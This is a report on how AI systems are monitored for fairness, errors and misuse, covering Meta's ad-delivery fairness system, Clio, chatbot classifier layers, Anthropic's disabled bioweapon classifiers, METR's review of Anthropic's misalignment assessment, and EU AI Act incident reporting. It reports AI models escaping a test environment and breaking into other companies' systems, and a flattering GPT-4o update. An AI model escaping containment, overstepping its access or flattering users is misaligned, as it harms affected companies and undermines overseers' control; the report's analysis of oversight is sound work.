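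According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data only when this is "strictly necessary" and synthetic or anonymised data would not do. They must limit re-use, secure the data with state-of-the-art measures and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The exception also covers deployers, and systems and models that are not high-risk. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 two EU data protection bodies had advised legislators to keep the strict necessity test and define the scope clearly.

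The inclusion of deployers matters a good deal for hospitals, because they have the patient records that the provider lacks. The duty to delete data fits less easily with monitoring. A hospital that needs three years to detect a gap must keep the ethnicity data for that long, and after correcting a bias it would want the same data to check that the bias has not returned. Sex and age are not special categories, so comparing men with women does not depend on the exception.

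### Many groups, many measures

If the hospital divides its patients by sex, minority or majority status, and three age bands, it gets 12 groups and, with the four fairness measures, 48 comparisons. At the usual 5% level, two or three will look unequal by chance even if the alert treats everybody alike.

If the hospital divided the 5% among the 48 comparisons to avoid these false alarms, it would need about 360 cases from a group such as minority women over 65 to detect the same 10-point gap. With five minority cases a month spread over six such groups, collecting that many would take 36 years.

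But leaving out the combinations can hide a serious fault. If the alert misses 30% of minority women and majority men but 10% of minority men and majority women, and the four groups are equally large, the miss rate is 20% for each sex and 20% for each ethnic group. Computer scientists call this fairness gerrymandering. A sensible compromise is to name a few important comparisons in advance and hold them to a strict standard, then treat anything unusual in the others as a lead to check on new data. Statisticians can also pull the estimates for small groups towards the overall average. This reduces false alarms but can hide much worse treatment of a small group.

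Software researchers have developed runtime monitors, programs that read a system's decisions as it makes them and keep a running estimate of a fairness measure, which someone must first choose. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) applies them to unfairness that builds up slowly. For instance, a bank might lend to two groups at equal rates every year, but if one group gets loans it can't repay, its credit scores will fall and its members will struggle to borrow later. The monitor warns when the bank's policy has led to an unfair distribution of scores. An outside body could run the monitor, because doing so doesn't require knowing how the lending system works.

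The monitors in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) only give warnings, though the same researchers have also built tools that alter a system's decisions to keep them fair. In *FairMon* (2026), Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues argue that existing monitoring tools were not designed for fairness and have serious shortcomings in practice. Their tool lets the user write a measure as a short formula, such as the probability of getting a loan given that the applicant is a woman. Whoever writes the formula decides what counts as unfair, so a watchdog that takes its formula from the company it monitors is not fully independent.

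When live cases are scarce, an auditor can also send test cases to the system instead of waiting for more. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), the auditor draws cases from a fixed pool one at a time and stops once it is clear whether the gap is within a set tolerance. If the auditor can see scores as well as decisions, it can use the scores too, but a test on scores is only a proxy for a test on decisions. The result applies to the people in the pool, who may differ from next year's applicants.

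### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Airbnb, the home-rental company, has tracked racial gaps among its US guests since 2020 in a programme called Project Lighthouse. A third party records each guest's perceived race, based on their first name and profile photo, and Airbnb receives only aggregate results, according to Hospitality Net's *How Airbnb is using data to make travel more open for all*. Airbnb does not ask guests their race, but perceived race is arguably a better measure than self-description for this purpose, because a host who discriminates is reacting to the same name and photo.

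The main measure is the booking success rate, the share of guests whose reservation is confirmed after they click "Reserve". Fortune's *Airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022) reports 2021 rates of 91.4% for Black guests and 94.1% for white guests, based on a random sample of 750,000 requests. In a sample this large, chance does not plausibly explain a gap of 2.7 points. Bookings failed for 8.6% of Black guests and 5.9% of white guests, so Black guests' bookings failed nearly one and a half times as often.

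Airbnb's work against discrimination includes making it easier for guests to receive reviews. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2025) reports that success rates rose for every group and that the gaps narrowed, which the company credits partly to its own changes. Comparing two dates can't establish how much those changes contributed, because the mix of guests, hosts and instant bookings may also have shifted. The success rate also leaves out anyone who gave up before clicking. In September 2026, Airbnb's website still described Project Lighthouse as in use but listed the 2024 update as the latest.

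### Meta's housing ads

Airbnb chose its own measure and set no public target, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had to agree on both with the US government. In June 2022 it settled a lawsuit alleging that its software showed housing ads to some groups more than others, even when the advertiser had not asked for this. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* records a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time. Meta also had to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

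*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how the system works. When an ad starts running, the system compares the people who have seen it with its eligible audience, the users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have recently been active. It takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes. The "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the ad's impressions (the times it is shown) and its share of the eligible audience. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, but 40% of impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10%. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bid in the automatic auctions that decide which ad a user sees, so that the under-represented group sees the ad more often.

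Under the agreement, a set share of housing ads must have a variance below 10%, and a smaller share must have one below 5%. The table compares these targets with the May to August 2024 results in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Variance limit | Target, ads with 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
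| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. Its results for race had improved since late 2023, when 58.8% of ads with 300 or more impressions were within the 5% limit, according to Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays and the Justice Department approved. But Guidehouse had little means of challenging Meta's figures. It recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied, so its answers unsurprisingly matched Meta's exactly. It had no data on individual users and built an artificial dataset to examine Meta's methods. On that dataset, the results changed with the probability cut-off for assigning a user to a race. Guidehouse considered Meta's cut-off of 50% reasonable because it is standard practice.

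Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by buying ads. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for 24 hours each, labelling one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them it fell below 5%. The researchers had to estimate the eligible audience from the adjusted ads themselves, which makes the system look more effective than it is. However, labelling an ad for a hair product as housing decreased the Black share of its audience from 60–65% to 43–44%, and that change does not depend on the estimate.

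Ads under Meta's system reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, the gap narrowed while both groups saw the ad less. Imana and colleagues split an advertiser's budget between groups instead, which reached more people in every group at lower cost than Meta's system. That requires knowing who belongs to which group, and *Into the Unknown* (2026) examines how to do it when demographic data are missing.

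The choice of measure also left large gaps in what the targets guarantee. Because the agreement counts impressions, showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman is treated as equal. Every ad above the minimum size also has the same weight, however many impressions it gets. Using a sample of political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that if Meta exempted the largest 19% of ads, as the 10% limit for race would allow, 79% of impressions would escape the limit. They did not show that Meta does this, but the reviewer did not check for it. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the system ignores disability, national origin and combined groups such as Black women.

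Meta extended the system to job and credit ads in October 2023, without binding targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was still 55–60% Black, close to the result with no adjustment. This was a small test of one ad, but it suggests the numerical targets made a difference.

The Justice Department had said that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Neither the department nor Meta appears to have announced what happened after that date. In mid-July, Meta's page about the system, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), carried no notice that the system had ended. The government's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists no reviewer's report on any period after August 2024. Meta may well still be running the system, but outsiders have no current figures to judge it by.

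### The incentive to measure

In US law, a practice has a disparate impact if it appears neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group. Where the law treats this as discrimination, a company can be liable without intending to discriminate, so it has a reason to look for unequal outcomes before a regulator does. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the concept in their rules and enforcement.

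On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, published a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the rule reverses 50 years of consistent interpretation. The bureau had already told Congress that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

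The change weakens the federal legal basis for the kind of testing Upstart agreed to, because personal loans are among the products most affected. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) also lists credit cards and many car loans. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some states, including New Jersey, recognise such claims under their own laws.

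A lender that offers only personal loans in a state without such a law now has little legal reason to compare approval rates by race. If it also lends in New Jersey, the comparison could help it correct a problem early, but could also give a plaintiff evidence. Some lenders will keep making the comparison because a gap can reveal creditworthy customers whom their model rejects, or because they expect a later administration to restore the old rule. Those that stop will find it hard to reconstruct the missing years, particularly for small groups, where even an uninterrupted record takes years to show whether there is a gap.

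## How do developers monitor chatbots and agents?

A chatbot's error rate is harder to estimate than a sepsis alert's. The alert makes one kind of prediction, and the patient's record usually shows later whether it was right. People use a chatbot for many different tasks, from debugging a program to writing a wedding speech, and no record shows what the right speech would have been. Before estimating an error rate, the developer has to decide what counts as an error in many different uses, and then find the errors among millions of conversations.

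### Why a general-purpose model is harder to watch

Most risk-management standards for AI predate general-purpose models, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, and they ask an organisation to begin by stating what its system is for. That is easy for a program that reads chest X-rays. But people can use a general-purpose model in many ways its developer did not choose, and its abilities depend on how they prompt it and which tools they connect it to, so any list of uses drawn up at release will be incomplete.

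A measure that suits one use may be useless for another. For example, invented details are a serious fault in a summary of medical notes but are expected in a short story. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that metrics are calculated differently for every use case, which had prevented their organisation from building a common monitoring platform. A model can also answer the same question differently at different times, so staff investigating a complaint may be unable to reproduce the answer that prompted it.

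An agent's final message may look fine even if the agent deleted the wrong file earlier in the task. Investigators therefore need a log of each action and of the permissions the agent had at the time. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the memory systems of current agents may not keep enough information to trace what happened.

Many people also use a model through another company's product. A travel firm, for example, might build a booking assistant on a model it rents. The model's developer may see the requests, if the contract allows it to keep them, but not what happens afterwards, such as a traveller going to the wrong airport. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 study of transparency among developers, which found that developers do not know how people use their models unless a customer tells them.

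### Layers of checks

Developers combine several checks that work at different speeds. According to Sidhu and colleagues, automatic classifiers screen users' messages and the model's replies during the conversation, and can block either. These classifiers have to be fast because the user is waiting. Exchanges they flag go to slower classifiers that do more computation, and other programs periodically analyse the stored logs for problems that the fast classifiers cannot detect.

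An invented example shows why developers use more than one layer of monitoring. Suppose 1,000 of a day's 10 million conversations are seriously harmful. A fast classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. That produces 950 correct flags and about 50,000 false ones, too many for any team to read. A slower model then rechecks the flagged conversations, keeping 95% of the harmful ones and 2% of the others. This leaves staff about 1,900 conversations to read, nearly half of them harmful.

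But the slower model never processes the 50 harmful conversations that the fast classifier missed. The developer can find out how many were missed only by checking unflagged conversations, and a random sample of these would contain about one harmful conversation in every 200,000.

User reports can reveal problems that nobody has built a classifier to detect. They are less useful when users like the fault or don't notice it. Many people liked the flattery of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, and someone who believes a false answer has no reason to report it.

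Developers also compare versions on live traffic with A/B tests, which work well for common reactions. By the formula in the previous section, a developer would need about 43,000 conversations with each version to detect a rise in thumbs-down ratings from 1% to 1.2%, and the developer of a popular chatbot could collect those quickly. But detecting a rise in a rare harm from 5 to 6 per 100,000 conversations would take about 8.6 million conversations with each version.

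Speed matters more for agents than for chatbots. If a reviewer finds a dangerous answer an hour later, the developer may still be able to warn the user, but it may not be able to recover money that an agent has sent. For the company's internal use of its models, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which examines what a model has already done, from blocking interventions, which can stop an action before it takes effect. Blocking interventions include sandboxes, reviews of code changes and some classifiers.

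### Clio

Classifiers look for problems that somebody has already described. To find other problems, Anthropic built Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which groups conversations by subject so that staff can see what people are using Claude for without reading the conversations.

A model first summarises each conversation in a sentence or so, under instructions to leave out private information. If someone pastes in a CV and asks for help, the summary might be "the user wants advice on improving a job application". Software then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means groups summaries with similar embeddings.

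Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private details. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description could still identify someone. Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad subjects such as writing to specific ones such as dark comedy. Analysts explore the result on a map. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

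Tamkin and colleagues tested the accuracy of these steps and how much private information remained after each.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Accurate summaries, random conversations | 93% |
| Accurate summaries, conversations flagged as potentially harmful | 98% |
| Artificial conversations matched to the right subject, ordinary subjects | 94% |
| Artificial conversations matched to the right subject, harmful subjects | 84% |
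| Private information in original conversations | About 10% |
| Private information in summaries | About 1.5% |
| Private information in group descriptions | None found |

Accuracy was lowest for harmful subjects, where a safety team needs it most. Tamkin and colleagues think part of the drop came from Claude's tendency to avoid such material, which made its summaries worse and also affected the artificial conversations it had written. Real conversations may also be harder to sort than artificial ones, which start from a single clear subject. Summaries of real conversations were most often wrong when the conversations were long and covered several topics.

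The privacy test found no private information in the group descriptions, but it was small. It covered 5,000 conversations, which would produce only about 50 descriptions if groups averaged 100 conversations, the size Tamkin and colleagues assume when they estimate costs. With so few descriptions, the true share containing private information could still be as high as 6%. Another limitation is that a model did the checking, though it had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly.

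*CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how well Clio would withstand someone trying to extract information from it, which an audit of ordinary conversations does not show. Tamkin and colleagues give no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because such guarantees are difficult to apply to written descriptions.

Anthropic's monitoring tool Clio has found abuse that was invisible in single conversations. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, and Anthropic banned the accounts. The company did not expect to foresee every misuse, so it also ran Clio after it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and in the months before that year's US elections.

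Anthropic also uses Clio to check its safety classifiers. A model gives each conversation a concern score from 1 to 5, and analysts look for groups where the score and the classifiers disagree. The classifiers had often flagged statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters, as well as job applications, possibly because these contain so much personal information. They had flagged only 60% of conversations in a group that asked for extremely sexual and violent fiction. This method treats the model's score as the correct answer. In a test on 200 conversations, the scores agreed well with people's ratings (rank correlation 0.84). However, the comparison will not reveal a kind of harm that both the model and the classifiers miss.

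Clio detects patterns, so it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. It also cannot show what people did after a conversation ended. Tamkin and colleagues treat its output as a source of leads, and Anthropic does not ban accounts based on a Clio group alone.

### Estimating how common a problem is

Developers also use classifiers to estimate how common certain kinds of conversation are. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. As shares of messages rather than users, the estimates were 0.05% and 0.01%. OpenAI cautioned that because such conversations are rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the numbers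 significantly.

Suppose that 500 in every million messages really do contain signs of suicidal planning. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of other messages will flag 450 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so the raw count is nearly three times too high. An analyst who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

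Here the formula gives (0.00145 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.001) = 0.0005, or 500 per million, which is correct. But if the false positive rate is 0.12% and the analyst assumes 0.1%, it gives about 720 per million, which is 44% too high. To measure the false positive rate precisely enough to rule out such a mistake, people would have to read about 100,000 harmless messages.

Having clinicians read a sample of the flagged messages and count how many were flagged correctly is much cheaper. This removes the false positives from the estimate, but it does not count the 50 real cases that the classifier missed, which make up only one in 20,000 of the unflagged messages. False positives distort the estimate more when developers count users instead of messages. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 200 harmless messages in a week would have an 18% chance of being wrongly flagged at least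 once. A usable estimate of users therefore needs a far more precise classifier or a further check.

Experts also disagree about such conversations. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether the model's replies were appropriate, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. The estimates are therefore credible as rough orders of magnitude, which is enough to show that a very large number of people talk to ChatGPT in a crisis. They do not measure whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition better or worse.

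In the same month, OpenAI published an estimate that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias, based on applying an automatic grader to a sample of real traffic. The figure looks small because it is a share of all replies, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If 2% of replies are about politics, 0.01% of all replies is 0.5% of the political ones.

Bias is also harder to define than a suicidal plan, and some of it does not show in a single reply. A chatbot might write a persuasive essay for one party and a weak one for its rival, with nothing objectionable in either. Detecting this requires matched pairs of requests, which users rarely supply. In a separate test, OpenAI used politically opposed versions of the same questions, but this measures the model's answers to OpenAI's questions, not the answers users receive.

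Outsiders cannot check these estimates without access to the conversations. The estimates are probably most useful to OpenAI, for comparing one month with the next, as long as it keeps the same classifier and users do not change how they write.

### Faults that automatic checks missed

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined how Microsoft learned of incidents in its generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. The study compared records of hundreds of thousands of these incidents with the same number from Microsoft's other cloud services.

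| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among reports from monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among reports from people | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Distinct monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

In the generative AI services, people were an important source of reports, and their reports were more reliable than those from the monitors. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because nearly half of these services were still in development or preview, and because engineers had adapted many of the monitors from tools for other kinds of software, which cannot detect wrong answers.

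Most of the incidents had little to do with the content of answers. In a subset of severe incidents studied closely, half involved slow or failing services and 36% involved failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved invalid output, such as poor answers or malfunctioning content filters, and users often identified these. The 38.3% figure also covers only incidents Microsoft knew about, so it excludes faults that neither a monitor nor a person reported. Microsoft's monitors may have improved since early 2024.

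Automatic reports usually name the failing service and often link to instructions for fixing it, so they reached the right team at the first attempt in 91% of cases, and engineers resolved the problems faster.

Anthropic had a similar experience in August and September 2025, when three faults made Claude's answers worse for several weeks. From 5 August, the company's systems sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but a routine change to how the system distributed traffic raised the figure to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. A faulty server setting introduced on 25 August occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A software update in the same week triggered a hidden bug in a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), which sometimes made the model choose the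 wrong next word.

Although users complained, Anthropic's staff took a long time to find the causes, and the company's account, published that September, explains why. Its tests did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different types of hardware, so the complaints looked inconsistent. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations unless users had submitted them as feedback. An average across all requests would have been a poor guide too, because about 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one request sent to the wrong type of server, and their later requests were likely to go to the same one. Anthropic promised to develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

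A monitor can also be switched off without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging of flagged exchanges, so the lack of alarms could be mistaken for a sign that no one was misusing Claude.

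Anthropic later had a model search everything the contractors had typed. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from exercises in which testers tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is somewhat reassuring, but the model may have missed some misuse among the 133 million exchanges. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were more likely than it had thought. A simple precaution would be to send harmless test messages that should trigger each classifier, through every route people can use to reach the model, and to investigate whenever a classifier fails to flag one.

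### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

In its August report, Anthropic also assessed misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in its February report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's best guess was that the rating was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

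METR had read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and it was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher level of risk if one existed. This matters more for future models than for present ones, because if a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, a more capable successor will need better monitoring to get the same rating.

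Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's report and did not test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. METR clarified some wording and improved part of its methodology after Anthropic's feedback, but changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic has since announced arrangements that give independent evaluators more information, and METR expects to carry out later reviews on different terms.

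Anthropic had also asked one of its own models to compare a draft of the report with internal documents. According to The Next Web, the model's review described one section as more reassuring than the full record supported, and criticised Anthropic for withholding an informative incident entirely instead of describing it in general terms. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. The model's review can't replace an independent one, but its conclusion about withheld evidence is similar to METR's.

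### Privacy against detail

Engineers looking for a fault and outside reviewers both need detail, but people tell chatbots things they would not want a stranger to read. Clio protects their privacy by setting a minimum size for groups of conversations, which can hide less common problems. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum. If a developer analyses one conversation in 100 and discards groups smaller than 50, a problem has to affect about 5,000 conversations before it is likely to appear.

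When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it leaves out the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and it can trace results back to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff have access. This exception is reasonable because Anthropic has to identify an account to ban it, but users' privacy then depends more on the company's internal discipline than on the design of the software.

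Business customers often get stronger privacy protection. Some have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, and Tamkin and colleagues excluded all business customers from their published results on how people use Claude. Rao and colleagues note that a developer's privacy commitments to companies may also prevent it from sharing logs with others. A bank has good reasons to insist on such terms, but the developer then knows least about some of the uses where mistakes are expensive, unless the bank monitors the system itself and reports what it finds.

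### Models that send nothing back

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer of such an open model receives no conversations or thumbs-down ratings from those copies. It can publish a corrected version, but it cannot withdraw the old one the way OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. Classifiers run only if whoever operates the copy installs them. Companies that host open models can monitor their own customers, but each sees only the use on its own service.

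Researchers have tried to fill part of this gap by offering free access to chatbots and publishing the conversations with users' consent, in collections including WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on these two and found a different mix of uses from Claude's. WildChat contained many requests to write instructions for an image generator, and LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test what a model would do. People who choose a free research website are evidently not typical users, and they may be even less like people who download a model to keep their conversations private.

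Open models make some monitoring easier for the organisations that run them. A hospital, for example, can keep complete logs on its own computers and compare them with patients' records without sending either to an outside company. The model also stays the same until the hospital replaces it, so an unannounced update cannot be the cause of a change in the results. But the hospital has to pay for the monitoring and find people able to do it. If it discovers a fault, the model's developer and other hospitals using the model will not learn of it unless somebody tells them.

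## Who is legally required to monitor and report?

The EU AI Act will make it a legal duty to pass on such findings, at least for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that score borrowers, grade students or filter job applications. If a software firm in Dublin sells a supermarket chain in Lyon a program that ranks CVs, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

### The provider's plan

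The Dublin firm must set up a monitoring system and write a plan for it. *Article 72*, in the AI Act Service Desk's official copy of the amended text, requires the firm to collect and analyse data on the program's performance throughout its lifetime. The firm uses these data to check that the program still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Where relevant, it must also study how the program interacts with other AI systems. For a CV-ranking program, these might include the chatbots that applicants use to write their CVs.

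Monitoring must be proportionate to the risks, but Article 72 doesn't say which measures to track or what result should count as an alarm. The European Commission was supposed to settle some of this by 2 February 2026 with a binding template and a list of what every monitoring plan must contain. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 replaced the binding template with guidance, due by 2 September 2027, that will include a template. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for companies, describes the new template as voluntary. A firm that tracks overall accuracy but never compares results for men and women could therefore argue that its plan complies, though the authorities might disagree.

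### The deployer's part

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the supermarket chain's duties. The chain must tell applicants that it is using the program, assign competent people to oversee it, and monitor it "on the basis of the instructions for use". The Dublin firm writes those instructions, so the chain mainly has to look for the problems the firm has told it about.

If the chain has reason to think the program may be dangerous or threaten people's rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using it and promptly inform both the authorities and either the firm or its distributor. If it finds that a serious incident has happened, it must tell the firm immediately, then any importer or distributor and the authorities.

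The chain must also keep the automatic logs it controls for a period that suits the program's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Six months is probably long enough to investigate one applicant's complaint but too short to detect many fairness faults. The hospital in the earlier example needed three years of cases to detect a 10-point gap. A deployer may keep logs for longer, but data protection law limits how long it can hold personal data without a good reason.

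### Reporting a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

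The incident a hiring program is most likely to cause is a breach of fundamental rights, because EU law prohibits discrimination in recruitment. Suppose the chain discovers in 2028 that the program ranks women below equally qualified men, and tells the Dublin firm on 1 March. The Dublin firm must report as soon as it establishes that the program caused the discrimination, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 16 March, 15 days after it became aware of the incident. These deadlines are in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

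The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. If the program had disadvantaged women in several countries, the firm might therefore have only two days.

The incident happened in France, so the firm reports to the French market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. It can send an incomplete report first and the rest later. It must then investigate and correct the fault, but it must tell the authorities before changing the program in any way that could obscure the cause.

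The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. It also informs the Commission and the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. It can demand the firm's documentation and training data, but it can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

If the Dublin firm built the program on its own general-purpose model, it would report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, instead of the French authority. The French authority would normally stay in charge if the firm rented the model from another company. If the authority cannot get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply it.

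It is less clear whether the firm would have to report the discrimination at all. The Commission's draft guidance, published in September 2025, covers indirect harm such as discriminatory selection of job applicants, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. But according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, a breach of fundamental rights is reportable under the draft only if the interference is significant and large in scale. Biased shortlists at one supermarket chain might not qualify. This limit would keep minor complaints away from regulators but also exclude many early cases that could reveal a fault in a widely sold program.

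The final guidance was due in August 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the Commission had still not published it around the time the amendment took effect. By then, only a few member states had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact, although this was also due in August 2025.

### When the duties begin

The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives that date for incident reports. This is formally correct, because the amendment did not postpone the articles on providers' monitoring plans and incident reports. But it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to hiring, credit scoring and other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery and lifts. Until December 2027,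 no system seems to count as high-risk, so the reporting duty applies to none. Deployers' duties start on the same dates.

Systems already on the market get a much longer exemption. If the Dublin firm starts selling its program before 2 December 2027, these duties will apply only if the design changes significantly after that date. The chain could use an unchanged program for years without any duty under the Act to monitor it. This gives the firm a reason to delay improvements, including ones that would make the program fairer. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

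### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most capable ones, already apply. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes the Act as requiring providers of these models to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents. They must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

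Since July 2025, these companies have been able to show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that follow it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must also assign internal responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

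In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones.

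*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. One reason for doubt is that the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. A company could argue that an internal evaluation of an unreleased model is therefore excluded, even if the model damages someone else's computers.

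The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents also broke into other companies' systems, for more information. Its questions include how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The request for a number suggests that earlier disclosures had not given the Commission a full count. Formal investigations could open in December 2026, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

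The same newsletter summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers say about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify those statements.

### The United States

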